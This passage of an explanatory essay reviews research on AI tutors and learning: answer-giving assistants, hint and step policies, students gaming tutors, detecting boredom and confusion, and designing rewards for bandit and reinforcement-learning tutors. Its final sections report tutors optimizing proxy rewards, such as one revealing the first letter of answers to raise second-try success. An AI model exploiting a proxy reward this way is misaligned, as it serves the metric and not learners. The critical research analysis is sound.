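The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three practice problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 with the assistant, because weak participants could pass by copying its answers. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a short test before the assistant appeared, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The smaller gap (0.20 SD) is the better estimate for fractions, and is still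 unlikely to be due to chance.

The evidence on persistence is more mixed. People who had used the assistant skipped significantly more problems in the first and third experiments, but not in the second. Skipping explains only part of the drop in solved problems. In the second experiment, people who had used the assistant solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, compared with 83% in the control group.

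Both groups saw the correct solution whenever they got a problem wrong, so the control group had explanations too. The assistant reduced the number of problems people worked out for themselves. Liu and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that instant answers change how long people expect a problem to take, which makes working alone feel slow.

At the end of the second experiment, people reported how they had used the assistant.

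| Main use of the assistant | People | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Getting hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| None | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so these results don't show that hints are safe and answers harmful. The 37 who ignored it practised much as the control group did but solved 12 percentage points more of the final problems, a difference the assistant's help can't explain. People who turn down an easy answer are probably keener or better at fractions, even though the groups' scores on the short first test did not differ significantly. The same selection could explain some of the gap between people who asked for hints and those who asked for answers.

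Each experiment lasted about 15 minutes, and the test followed within minutes of practice, so the results can't show whether the harm lasts until the next day or grows with months of use. A randomized trial by Barcaui (2025) tested undergraduates weeks after they had studied with ChatGPT, and Liu and colleagues describe its result as a lasting drop in performance. They also cite Shen and Tamkin's 2026 study of programmers as evidence that AI help can weaken skills, but count it among the studies limited by small samples.

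### Trials in which AI help improved learning

Other trials found that AI help improved learning. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes an experiment with fewer than 200 students in an introductory course. Students who worked with an AI tutor in their dormitories learned more than twice as much as students who attended the usual class, and took less time. The 19-university trial by Li and colleagues also found gains on unaided exams. Its tools included coaches that asked questions instead of giving answers.

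These trials gave students a different form of help from a plain chat that hands over answers. In *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes*, Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan (2025) instructed GPT-4 to run homework sessions for high-school students learning English, giving feedback and asking follow-up questions.

The measured benefit of help also depends on what the comparison group has. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 participants practised mathematics with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no help. Learning gains were 17% with ChatGPT's hints and 1.85% with no help. Gains were also larger with ChatGPT's hints than with the human tutors' hints, but that difference could be due to chance. Participants with no help may have stayed stuck. The Turkish pupils without a chatbot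 had textbooks, notes and a lesson they had just heard, so a chatbot had much less to add. In the terms of the earlier example, an explanation is most useful to learners whose $p$ is low, and $p$ depends partly on what other resources they have.

### Showing steps only on request

Tutors can also give too much help by breaking problems into too many steps. *Static, Dynamic, or Adaptive?* (Reddig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an algebra tutor at technical colleges in the US state of Georgia. Students chose whether to use the tutor, and many had jobs and families. In earlier interviews, students had called its long lists of steps overwhelming.

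The researchers randomly assigned 110 students to three versions of the tutor for the whole course. The first showed every step and required students to complete them all. A factoring problem could have 10 to 20 boxes to fill in. The second began the same way but removed steps as the tutor's estimate of the student's mastery rose. The third showed only a box for the final answer, with a button that added the next step.

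| | Every step shown | Steps removed with mastery | Steps on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finishing a problem once started | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| Average course grade | 65% | 76% | 79% |

After accounting for differences between class sections, students who saw steps only on request had course grades 9.8 points higher than those who saw every step. Students whose version removed steps had grades 7.6 points higher, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Showing steps only on request made the tutor less daunting, and students with that version also completed about 239 more problems each than those who saw every step.

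Reddig and colleagues conclude that the extra practice was the main reason for the higher grades, but their evidence for this is weak. They estimate that it accounts for 28% of the improvement, with a margin of error that runs from zero to more than 100%. Students also chose how many problems to do, so those who did more may have differed in other ways. Practice without listed steps may have been better preparation for exams, which don't list the steps either. The grades are for the whole course, so they reflect more than what students could do unaided after a delay.

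The button for extra steps was also hard to exploit, because any step a student added became compulsory. Asking for help therefore meant more boxes to fill in, whereas asking a plain chatbot for help removes the work.

### Choosing a rule for help

Developers who want to stop learners from skipping the work have several options, and each fails in a different way.

**Delaying help** gives learners time to think before they can see a hint. In *Nuances in Efficacy of Computer-Based Learning Platforms*, Vanacore (2024) analysed data from a trial of algebra software in American middle schools and found that the students most prone to gaming may learn more when hints and feedback come later. This is a reason to delay help for students who misuse it, rather than for everyone. A student who has no idea how to begin gains nothing from waiting and may leave. If the delay is only a few seconds, students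 who want the answer can look away until it appears.

**Giving only hints** prevented most of the harm in the Turkish trial, but did not raise exam scores above those of the textbook group. It also depends on the tutor not giving away answers. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* cites research by Ashok Kumar and Lan (2024), who asked language models to write Socratic questions, which are meant to lead students to an answer without stating it. The models' questions frequently gave the solution away. Developers can penalize this when they train a model, but if a tutor never shows a solution, students who can't turn a hint into a next step never get the worked example that would teach them how.

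**Requiring an attempt first** avoids this, because the tutor can explain everything once the learner has tried. In the earlier invented example, a learner who tries a step and reads the explanation only after failing gains

$$p + 0.4(1-p)$$

points on average. A learner with a $p$ of 0.4 gains 0.64 points this way, compared with 0.4 from either working alone or reading the explanation at once. The calculation assumes that a failed attempt costs no time or motivation, which is optimistic for beginners. Trying first raised scores in Deslauriers and colleagues' physics classes, but left some students frustrated or confused.

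A student can easily evade the rule by typing any number to unlock the explanation. A tutor can reject an obviously random answer, but not a plausible guess. It could instead ask for a line of working, or follow the explanation with a similar problem for the student to solve alone. The similar problem would test whether the student learned anything from the explanation, however they reached it.

**Fading help** means giving a lot of help at first and withdrawing it as the learner improves. It suits beginners in principle, but in Reddig and colleagues' trial the students started with the same long list of steps that had put others off. The software also removed steps in a fixed order, based on average mastery across the whole problem, so it could hide a step that a student still needed and keep one that the student had mastered. Mastery estimates may also be too high for students who have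 gamed the system by copying answers, and the tutor will then withdraw their help.

Letting learners decide when to get help, as the Georgia tutor did with its extra steps, works only if they ask when they need it. Roll and colleagues found that some students act as though they should guess whenever they don't know the answer. A tutor that waits for these students to ask may never help them, so tutors need to offer a hint after repeated errors.

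All these rules are harder to enforce when students can open another chatbot. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* warns that researchers usually test tutors on motivated volunteers, not on exhausted students facing a deadline. A student whose assignment is due in an hour may leave a tutor that gives only hints and get the answer elsewhere. The tutor's logs would then show less gaming, even though the student had stopped learning from it.

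## Responding to frustration, confusion and boredom

A tutor that sets hard problems and holds back answers will confuse and frustrate some students, and any tutor will bore some. These three feelings relate to learning differently, though a developer who wants users to feel comfortable will try to remove them all. Most studies link boredom to poorer learning. The findings on frustration and confusion are mixed, and in one large experiment the lesson that caused more of both also led to better scores a week later.

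### Measuring how students feel

According to D'Mello and Graesser (2014), people become confused when they reach an impasse or meet a contradiction or something too new to make sense of. Baker, Cloude and colleagues (2025) define frustration in *The Confrustion Constellation* as what people feel when something keeps them from a goal. Researchers usually study these two states alongside boredom and engaged concentration (close, absorbed attention to a task).

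Some researchers send trained observers into classrooms, as in the 2004 study of gaming the system. A student who slouches and asks to do something else counts as bored, one who scratches their head and keeps looking at the same part of the screen counts as confused, and one who bangs on the keyboard counts as frustrated. Other researchers ask students to report their own emotions, either during the session or afterwards while watching a video of themselves.

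Neither method can follow thousands of students for a year, so researchers also build detectors, which are programs that estimate students' feelings from a tutor's logs. In *Towards an Understanding of Affect and Knowledge from Student Interaction*, San Pedro, Baker and colleagues (2013) used detectors trained on 3,075 observations of 229 students using ASSISTments, the mathematics platform in Matlen's interleaving study. They then ran these on the logs of 8,454 students.

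Students and observers often disagree about what the students are feeling. *The Half-Life of Epistemic Emotions* (Zambrano, Ocumpaugh and colleagues, 2025) studied 122 middle-school students playing Crystal Island, a game about finding the cause of a disease outbreak. The students reported their feelings at certain points in the game, while observers recorded how the students seemed to feel.

| State | Share of students' 463 reports | Share of observers' 1,716 records |
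|---|---|---|
| Boredom | 32% | 5% |
| Engaged concentration | 29% | 82% |
| Confusion | 13% | 7% |
| Frustration | 8% | 5% |

The reports and observations came at different moments and used slightly different lists of feelings, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a sixfold difference in boredom. A bored student who keeps facing the screen may look focused to an observer. A detector learns to reproduce its training labels, so one trained on observers' labels will find much less boredom than one trained on students' reports.

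Detectors are also not very accurate. In *From Reaction to Anticipation*, Zambrano, Baker and colleagues collected 544 reports from ASSISTments students and trained several detectors on the 265 that came at least three minutes into a session. They checked how often a detector gave a higher score to a moment when a student reported a feeling than to a moment when a student did not. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best detectors were right 73% of the time for frustration, 67% for confusion, 64% for boredom and 50% for engaged concentration.

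At 64%, a boredom detector might flag 60% of the moments when students are bored and 40% of the rest. If students are bored 18% of the time, which is boredom's share of all 544 reports, then out of 100 moments the detector would flag about 11 of the 18 bored ones and 33 of the other 82. Three-quarters of its alarms would be false, so the tutor's response to an alarm has to be harmless to a student who was working happily.

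### From confusion to boredom

*Emotions in Action* (Zambrano, Ocumpaugh and colleagues, 2026) summarizes D'Mello and Graesser's influential 2012 model of how confusion, frustration and boredom lead to one another. In this model, a student who is concentrating reaches an impasse and becomes confused. Students who resolve the confusion return to concentration and may have learned something more deeply. Those who don't resolve it become frustrated and, if they stay stuck, bored and disengaged.

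Researchers test such models by checking whether one state follows another more often than chance would predict. A common measure is

$$L = \frac{\Pr(\text{next} \mid \text{previous}) - \Pr(\text{next})}{1 - \Pr(\text{next})}$$

If frustration makes up 10% of all observations but 19% of those straight after confusion, then $L$ is (0.19 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 0.1. A value of 0 means the first state makes no difference to how likely the second is, and 1 means the second always follows the first.

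Several studies misused this measure by dropping every case in which a student stayed in the same state, because the researchers wanted to study changes of state. Suppose there are four equally common states and students move between them at random. With the repeats removed, each of the other three states follows a third of the time instead of a quarter, so $L$ is (1/3 − 1/4) / (3/4), or about 0.11. Researchers who compare that figure with 0 will mistake random movement for a pattern.

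*A Re-Analysis and Synthesis of Data on Affect Dynamics in Learning* (Karumbaiah and colleagues, 2021) corrected the error in ten earlier datasets, and the results did not match D'Mello and Graesser's model. Baker and colleagues report that confused students were less likely than chance to become frustrated. Developers therefore have little reason to assume that every confused student is on the way to boredom. However, the re-analysis examines only which state comes next, so it doesn't show whether unresolved confusion harms learning.

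### Boredom in three learning environments

*Better to Be Frustrated than Bored* (Baker, D'Mello and colleagues, 2010) made the strongest early case for worrying about boredom more than frustration. It studied students using a tutor that holds typed conversations (AutoTutor), a puzzle game (The Incredible Machine) and an algebra tutor (Aplusix). In the table, $L$ measures how much more likely than chance a student in a given state was to be in it again at the next observation. The calculations include repeated states, so 0 is the right baseline.

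| | AutoTutor | The Incredible Machine | Aplusix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 28 US undergraduates | 36 Philippine high-school students | 140 Philippine high-school students |
| Who judged their feelings | The students, from video | Observers | Observers |
| Time between observations | None | 40 seconds | 3 minutes |
| $L$ for boredom | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| $L$ for confusion | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
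| $L$ for frustration | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Boredom was the most persistent of the three in every environment, although the figure for the puzzle game comes from only eight students and narrowly misses statistical significance. Boredom was also fairly rare. Averaged over all students, boredom and frustration each took up about 5% of the time, compared with 13% for confusion and 60% for engaged concentration.

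The researchers also found that bored students in Aplusix were more likely than chance to be gaming the system at the next observation. None of the 121 students who were ever confused, or the 39 who were ever frustrated, gamed straight afterwards. In the puzzle game, boredom had no significant link with gaming overall, but three students who were bored more than a third of the time gamed after 26% of their bored moments.

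This study did not compare bored students' test scores with other students'. Its evidence that boredom reduces learning is indirect: boredom is linked to gaming, which is associated with lower scores, and bored students learned less in earlier AutoTutor studies. The study is also observational, so a problem that a student finds hopeless could cause both the boredom and the gaming. In that case, cheering the student up would not stop the gaming.

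### Links with test scores

A 2022 review by Karumbaiah and colleagues covered 39 studies of how students' feelings relate to their results. As Zambrano and colleagues summarize it, engaged concentration consistently went with better results and boredom with worse ones, apart from a few studies that found no link or a slightly positive one. Most studies found no link for frustration. For confusion, some found a positive link, some a negative one, and many found none. Nearly all of this evidence is correlational.

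Pardos, Baker and colleagues (2014), in *Affective States and State Tests*, followed students over a school year. They ran detectors on every action students took in ASSISTments and compared the results with scores on the state mathematics exam. Students who concentrated more tended to score higher. Students who were frustrated more often also tended to score higher, which surprised the researchers.

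The link between boredom or confusion and exam scores depended on what students were doing. ASSISTments responds to a wrong answer by breaking the problem into smaller questions. Students who were bored while attempting the original problems tended to score lower on the exam, but those who were bored during the smaller questions tended to score higher. Confusion showed a similar pattern. Perhaps going through the steps one at a time bores students who already understand most of them. A developer who measured only the total time each student was bored would miss this difference.

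In *Exploring Relationships Between Temporal Patterns of Affect and Student Learning*, Botelho, Adjei and colleagues (2022) measured learning with a question that ASSISTments gave students a week after they had mastered a skill. They sorted 3,065 assignments into five groups by how students' estimated feelings changed over time, and accounted for earlier accuracy. In several groups, bored students did worse a week later. In the group with the lowest scores overall, students with high frustration were about twice as likely to answer correctly as those with low frustration.

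Botelho and colleagues suggest that struggling students can succeed only by persisting, which is frustrating. Those who aren't frustrated may have stopped trying. This explanation is plausible, but the positive link appeared in one of five groups, and the analysis tested several feelings in each group, so the result needs to be replicated.

Boredom could also result from not understanding. In San Pedro and colleagues' data, boredom was slightly more common on skills that students probably didn't know, although theories of motivation often predict that students get bored when work is too easy. The difference in boredom between the best-known and least-known skills was only about 5 percentage points. Frustration was also more common on skills students probably didn't know, but it rose on skills they knew very well too. The estimates of boredom and knowledge came from the same logs, which may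 have produced some of the link between them. Still, if weak students are bored because they have given up, part of the correlation between boredom and low scores reflects what they knew before they started.

### Brief and prolonged confusion

If confusion helps students who resolve it and harms those who don't, its average effect could be close to zero even if both effects are large. Researchers have tried to separate the two cases by how long confusion lasts. In a 2011 study of students learning to program, Lee and colleagues found that those with more prolonged confusion got lower marks in their mid-term exam (a correlation of −0.34). Students whose confusion was brief and followed by a longer stretch without it got higher marks (0.23). But the researchers had no test scores from before the course, so weaker programmers may have been confused for longer and would have done worse in the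 exam anyway.

Liu and Pataranutaporn (2013), in *Sequences of Frustration and Confusion, and Learning*, added a test before the lesson. They studied 85 students who spent two class sessions on a lesson in Cognitive Tutor Algebra, and used detectors to label each 20-second interval as confused, frustrated or neither. They then correlated how often each student had each kind of three-label run, which lasted one minute, with the student's improvement between the two tests.

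| Confused or frustrated for | Share of one-minute runs | Correlation with improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None of the minute | 90.3% | −0.28 |
| 20 seconds | 8.5% | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| 40 seconds | 1.0% | 0.19 to 0.21 |
| The whole minute | 0.2% | 0.01 |

Liu and Pataranutaporn conclude that brief episodes of confusion or frustration are associated with more learning and long ones with less, and later papers often cite the study for both claims. But their results show no link between learning and episodes that lasted a full minute. The whole dataset contained only about 70 such episodes, fewer than one per student, so the study had little chance of detecting harm from long episodes.

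The positive link for brief episodes is also weaker than it appears. Students with lower scores on the first test were confused and frustrated more often, but these feelings had no significant link with scores on the second test. Because improvement is the second score minus the first, any feeling that is more common among students with low first scores but unrelated to second scores will automatically be correlated with improvement. Students who start low have more room to improve, and those who were unlucky on the first test will tend to do better on the next. The struggling students did catch up, possibly because of the tutor, but the data can't show that being confused helped them.

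### Experiments that confused students

D'Mello and colleagues tested the effect of confusion more directly by causing it. In their experiments, which Nicholson describes in *Confusion Helps Us Learn*, people watched an animated tutor and an animated student discuss possible flaws in a scientific study. Sometimes the two characters contradicted each other or said something wrong. The participants then had to decide whose opinion had more scientific merit. In some versions, they also read a text that could clear up the confusion.

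People scored higher on the final test when a contradiction had confused them, but not when it hadn't, according to a summary on the website Mempowered. The researchers found this only when they judged confusion by people's choices between the two opinions. People's own reports of confusion did not predict what they learned, which is another reason for tutors not to rely on asking people whether they are confused.

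The researchers controlled who saw a contradiction but not who was confused by it, and the people who noticed that two statements couldn't both be true may have been paying closer attention all along. The experiments also gave participants a reason, and sometimes the means, to work out the answer. We shouldn't expect the same result from a tutor that confuses students and then moves on. The Victorian Academy of Teaching and Leadership (2024) makes a similar point by comparing confusion to fertiliser, which does nothing for a garden that nobody has planted or watered.

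In *More confusion and frustration, better learning*, Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues (2019) studied a more practical way of making students think about contradictions. They re-analysed data from 598 sixth graders at five US schools who had been learning decimals. Many children this age believe, for instance, that 0.625 is larger than 0.82 because it has more digits, or that 1.9 + 0.2 is 1.11.

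The original researchers had randomly assigned each student to one of two lessons. In one, students solved problems and answered a question or two about why the solution was correct. In the other, they saw the same problems with a wrong answer from an imaginary student, and had to explain the mistake, correct it, and explain the correct answer. Every third problem was ordinary practice, the same for both groups. All the students took a test before the lessons, immediately after them, and a week later.

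To measure struggle, two coders read 1,600 records of students working on a problem and marked those in which the student seemed confused or frustrated. Coders can't tell the two apart from logs alone, so Richey and colleagues treated them as one state. In one record, a student tried 15 different positions on a number line, jumping back and forth, before finding the right one. The researchers trained a detector on these records and ran it on every student's logs.

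Students who corrected wrong answers were confused or frustrated more often than those who solved problems, and they scored higher on the test a week later. But within each group, students who were confused or frustrated more often scored lower. Richey and colleagues had expected these students to score higher, and they conclude that students probably learned more from correcting wrong answers despite their confusion and frustration.

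As in the earlier example about ratings, comparing students who had the same lesson gives the opposite answer to comparing the lessons. Within a lesson, students who struggled more scored lower, most likely because they knew less. A developer who relied on that correlation would have picked the lesson with less struggle, which taught less.

The experiment has weaknesses. Correcting a wrong answer took four or five steps and solving a problem took two or three, so students who corrected answers had more chances to get stuck and did more explaining. The researchers left out 119 students who did not finish in time. If the longer lesson lost more of the weaker students, its average score would be misleadingly high. Even so, the results are a good reason not to reject a lesson merely because students find it more confusing.

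### Tutors that respond to emotions

D'Mello and Graesser built a version of AutoTutor that detected boredom, confusion and frustration and responded with supportive remarks. Zambrano and colleagues report that students learned more with it than with the ordinary version, and that the benefit was larger for those who knew less about the subject. *A Time for Emoting* (D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues, 2010) reports that weaker students gained in the second of two sessions but not in the first, and that students who already knew more did not benefit in either session. Encouragement may do little for students who aren't discouraged, and it takes time away from the subject.

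Other attempts have had less success. Padron-Rivera and colleagues built a tutor that offered hints when it detected confusion or frustration and congratulated students on correct answers, but this did not change how students felt. DeFalco and colleagues sent frustrated students one of three kinds of motivational message. Students who got messages about their ability to succeed learned more than students who got none, but the benefit disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment in a less frustrating version of the software.

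Zambrano and colleagues think these tutors may respond too late, after the feeling has set in, so they trained detectors to predict feelings. The detectors did better than chance up to 120 seconds ahead for confusion, 50 seconds for boredom and 40 seconds for frustration. Such warnings seem most useful for boredom. A tutor that used them to prevent all confusion would also prevent the confusion that students resolve and learn from. In the decimals experiment, that could have meant removing the wrong answers that made the lesson effective.

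### Making practice more enjoyable

A developer can try to make the whole tutor more fun instead of responding to boredom one student at a time. Long and Aleven (2017) tested this approach in *Educational Game and Intelligent Tutoring System* by randomly assigning 190 seventh and eighth graders to practise solving equations for five class periods with either DragonBox, a popular commercial game, or Lynnette, an intelligent tutoring system. In DragonBox, players move pictures around to leave a box alone on one side of the screen, and numbers and letters gradually replace the pictures. Lynnette gives feedback and hints on each step of solving an ordinary equation.

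Students who used the game DragonBox enjoyed themselves more and solved many more problems than those who used Lynnette, but they did significantly worse on a paper test afterwards. They learned too little from each problem for the extra problems to make up for it. Some of Lynnette's advantage may come from practice that looked more like the test, but the result is no less relevant to schools, because pupils have to solve equations in ordinary notation. The experiment compared two complete products, so it can't show which features of DragonBox were at fault.

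Developers also add "seductive details", which are interesting but irrelevant to the point of the lesson, such as stories about people struck by lightning in a lesson on how lightning forms. *Keep It Coherent* (Sundararajan and Adesope, 2020), a meta-analysis of experiments on seductive details, found that they lowered learning by 0.33 SD on average. One explanation is that the stories take up some of learners' limited attention. Another is that learners organize what they remember around the people in the story instead of the electric charges in the cloud.

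Game elements can also help. *The Gamification of Learning* (Sailer and Homner, 2020) combined experiments that added features such as points, badges or stories to lessons. Gamification raised learning by 0.49 SD on average, motivation by 0.36 SD, and measures of what students did by 0.25 SD. Among the more rigorous experiments, only the effect on learning held up reliably, though a developer might fear the opposite, that students would enjoy a game but learn nothing from it.

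These results are compatible if the effect of an addition depends on where it directs students' attention. A badge for explaining a mistake correctly gives students a reason to think about the mistake, while a story about a lightning victim gets them thinking about something other than the lesson. Neither review tested this idea by comparing the two kinds of addition directly, and DragonBox shows that a game can be entirely about equations and still teach them less well. But developers can use the idea as a first check on any new feature, by asking whether students have to do the mathematics to enjoy it.

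### Deciding when to respond

How long to wait depends partly on how long the feelings usually last. Zambrano and colleagues' study of Crystal Island measured this by half-life, the time after which half of all episodes of a feeling have ended. If a feeling has a half-life of $h$ seconds, the share of episodes still going after $t$ seconds is roughly

$$2^{-t/h}$$

The table compares their results with a 2018 study of ASSISTments by Botelho and colleagues.

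| State | Crystal Island, detector trained on students' reports | Crystal Island, detector trained on observers | ASSISTments, detector trained on observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion | 51 seconds | 40 seconds | 29 seconds |
| Frustration | 66 seconds | 74 seconds | 69 seconds |
| Boredom | 93 seconds | 319 seconds | 173 seconds |

Based on the Crystal Island figures, 12% to 19% of confusion episodes would last more than two minutes, compared with 28% to 33% for frustration and 41% to 77% for boredom. These estimates depend heavily on the method. In an earlier laboratory study, D'Mello and Graesser had students and judges label videos of AutoTutor sessions, and every state, including boredom, had a half-life below 30 seconds. But boredom outlasted confusion in both studies that used detectors in classrooms, and it was the most persistent state in Baker and colleagues' three environments.

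These figures suggest waiting before responding to confusion, because most episodes end without help. But they can't show when a student is stuck. Under the formula, a student who has been confused for three minutes is as likely to stop being confused in the next 40 seconds as one who has just become confused. Real episodes don't fit the formula perfectly, but duration alone is weak evidence that a student is stuck. An episode can also end because the student gave up. A tutor therefore has to look for signs of progress, such as a new approach or a smaller error.

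| State | What the logs show | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion or frustration | Less than about two minutes, or the student is still making progress | Leave the student to work |
| Confusion | Longer, with the same error repeated or no new attempt | Give a hint on that step, then a worked example if the hint fails |
| Frustration | Longer, without progress | Give the same help, and offer a short break |
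| Boredom | Signs of boredom in two checks, about a minute apart | Change the task, depending on what the student knows |

No experiment has tested this rule as a whole. The two-minute figure is a starting value taken from half-lives measured in a game, and Liu and Pataranutaporn note that what counts as brief probably depends on the subject. A programmer may need ten minutes to find an error, while spending that long on a one-line equation would be a sign of trouble.

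The limit may also need to differ between students. In Crystal Island, students with little interest in science stayed confused for longer than very interested ones (half-lives of 63 and 37 seconds, using the observer-trained detector). Students who were confident about science stayed frustrated for longer than those who weren't (87 and 59 seconds). Confident students may be more willing to tolerate frustration, so a long episode could reflect persistence, and interrupting them might do more harm than good.

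What students do while confused may matter more than how long they stay confused. In *Emotions in Action*, Zambrano and colleagues studied the same game and found that students who turned to its worksheet to organize their findings when confused tended to learn more (a rank correlation of 0.27). Students who wandered around outside the buildings when frustrated, where there was no science to do, tended to learn less (−0.26). The researchers tested 175 such correlations, and none remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. But 19 were significant before the correction, more than the 4 to 15 expected by chance, so some of the links are probably real. A tutor could remind a confused student to write down what they know so far, without revealing the answer.

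The evidence on breaks is less clear. In an earlier study of Crystal Island, Sabourin and Lester found that students who became confused learned more if they kept working, but those who became frustrated did better if they took a break to explore the island. This seems to conflict with the later result about wandering outside. The later study also found a weak positive link between learning and pausing inside a building while frustrated, so a short pause near the task may work better than leaving it. Until someone tests this by assigning breaks at random, a tutor should offer breaks instead of imposing them.

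The main risk in responding to boredom is assuming that bored students need a challenge, and so giving harder problems to the many who are bored because they are lost. The tutor's estimate of what a student knows can help distinguish those who are lost from those who need a challenge. If a bored student has probably mastered the skill, the tutor can let them skip ahead or give them a problem that combines it with another skill. Otherwise, the student needs an explanation or an easier step towards the same problem. Because most boredom alarms are likely to be false, the tutor can wait until the current problem ends before making either change. A student who was concentrating all along then misses only the next problem in the queue.

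## Writing the reward for a tutor trained by machine

A developer can let an algorithm make many teaching decisions, such as how hard the next problem should be, which hint to show and when to explain. The algorithm tries different actions and repeats the ones that earn the most reward, so the developer's main job is to decide what earns reward. Someone tuning a tutor by hand may notice when a change makes no educational sense, but the algorithm selects actions only by the reward they earn.

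### Bandits

The simplest of these algorithms is the multi-armed bandit, whose name comes from the problem of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. In a tutor, each machine might correspond to one of five hints for the same question. The algorithm tries every hint on some learners, records the rewards, and gives the hints that earn higher rewards to a growing share of later learners. It still tries the others occasionally, in case its early estimates were wrong. A contextual bandit also uses information about each learner, so it can choose different hints for different people.

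*Interface design optimization as a multi-armed bandit problem* (Lomas, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2016) compared bandits with random assignment in two experiments on game design. The bandits searched the possible designs quickly, but the researchers concluded that people must stay involved to make sure the system optimizes the right metric. In Battleship Numberline, for instance, a bandit rewarded for estimates per session would have settled on the largest targets, even though players seemed to improve more slowly with them.

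Bandits can also make this kind of mistake harder to discover. Rafferty, Ying and Williams point out in *Statistical Consequences of using Multiarmed Bandits to Conduct Adaptive Educational Experiments* that bandits appeal to schools mainly because more students get the more helpful version while the experiment is still running. But this can make the groups very uneven, and comparisons between them less precise. If a bandit gives version A to 900 of 1,000 learners and version B to 100, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 1.7 times as wide as with an even split. When the reward is engagement, the developer learns least about the versions that people leave soonest, even though one of those may teach the most.

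### Quick rewards and slow ones

The CK-12 science tutor uses a bandit to choose what help students see after a wrong answer. Its data show why developers use quick rewards even when they care about slower outcomes. Schmucker and colleagues tested whether the forms of help for each question differed in effect. They found significant differences on 70.5% of questions when they judged help by the student's second try, but on only 11.0% when they judged it by the student's estimated ability over the whole session.

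The ability estimate for a session depends on many other questions, so one hint changes it only slightly. On the average biology question, the best and worst forms of help differed by 0.230 in the share of correct second tries, with a variance of 0.221. They differed by 0.302 in the ability estimate, with a variance of 3.621. The number of students needed to detect a difference is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the difference. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a developer would need about 65 students per form of help using second tries and about 620 using the ability estimate. Even 620 is probably too low, because noise exaggerates the difference between the best and worst forms of help.

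As a result, choosing help by the ability estimate often meant choosing whichever option had scored well by chance. For the average question, training on second-try success alone raised students' ability estimates the most. Schmucker and colleagues therefore wrote a rule that decides question by question. By default, the tutor uses the form of help that most often led to a correct second try. It uses the form with the highest combined reward (the weighted sum of second-try success and ability) only if that form's combined reward is significantly higher.

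Across 1,336 biology questions, this rule raised the share of correct second tries to 66%, compared with 55% when help was chosen at random. It also raised the average ability estimate from 0.06 to 0.10. Training on second tries alone produced nearly the same results, partly because the rule falls back on second tries for most questions. The choice of reward made a clear difference only on the minority of questions with enough data to reveal a conflict.

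The researchers then tested the trained tutor on real students, randomly assigning 166,000 practice sessions to help chosen either by the tutor or at random. The trained tutor significantly improved students' results, but these were all measured during the practice session, so the trial can't show whether students remembered more later.

For nearly a third of fill-in-the-blank and short-answer questions, the tutor chose to reveal the first letter of the answer. This makes the second try easier but may teach students little about the science, which is a reason to check whether they learn from it.

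### Reinforcement learning

A bandit algorithm treats each choice as separate, while reinforcement learning is designed for sequences of choices in which an early action affects what happens later. A tutor that answers a student's question with another question may get a worse reply now but a better one five messages later, and reinforcement learning can give the earlier message credit for that.

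Researchers have used reinforcement learning to order lessons and exercises since the 1960s. *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* used it to assign work to online learners. The scheduler did better than two simpler ways of assigning work on a combined measure of learning gains, number of assignments and dropout. A scheduler can do well on such a measure by saving learners time, even if they learn no more.

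Each message from a tutor built on a language model is an action. The model holds many conversations, each conversation gets a score at the end, and training makes the messages in higher-scoring conversations more likely. Training this way takes far more conversations than a school could supply. A typical run for EDUARDO, one of the tutors described below, used about 25,600 conversations in 10 to 12 hours. Researchers therefore replace the learner with a simulated student, usually another language model.

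### Rewarding how a conversation looks

Developers can reward features of the tutor's messages without measuring what the student can do afterwards. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Answering*, did this for a tutor that discusses science with Chinese primary-school children. The reward for each message was

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{cog}} + \beta R_{\text{eng}} - \gamma R_{\text{dir}}$$

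The first term is higher when the tutor's message demands deeper thinking than the child's question did. The last penalizes the tutor for using scientific words that the child was supposed to discover. For the middle term, $R_{\text{eng}}$, which stands for engagement, software looked for features such as analogies, rhetorical questions and extreme language, which had tended to go with follow-up questions from real children. This is a proxy for a proxy, because the features only suggest that a child will reply, and a reply is not evidence of learning.

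Wang and colleagues tested the tutor on 30 questions with a simulated child. They counted a success when the child stated the right concept within four rounds and the tutor had not used any of its key terms. The tutor succeeded on 15 questions after learning only from example conversations, 19 after reinforcement learning without the penalty, and 13 after reinforcement learning with it. The researchers suggest that the penalty discouraged the tutor from using scientific vocabulary it needed for good hints. With so few questions, the difference could be due to chance. The study didn't include a version trained without the engagement term, so that term's effect is unknown.

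Another option is to have a judge model score the whole conversation. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used one to score eight qualities, including accuracy, not giving away answers, adapting to the student and emotional support. A separate judge model gave the tutor an average of 69 out of 100 before training and 84 after. In blind comparisons, teachers also preferred it to other open tutoring systems. A pleasant manner probably inflates a judge model's score less than a student's rating. But the score is still an opinion of the lesson, and a student can learn little from a lesson that follows every recommended practice.

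### Testing the student on the same problem

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, based the reward on what the student could do after the conversation. Training their tutor, later named TutorRL, repeated four steps:

1. The tutor and a simulated student exchange up to 16 messages about a mathematics problem that the student gets right between 1% and 60% of the time alone.
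2. The student answers the same problem several times, with the whole conversation still in view. The share of correct answers is the solve rate, $r_{\text{sol}}$.
3. Judge models read the conversation and reject it if the tutor gave away the answer or was unhelpful in other ways.
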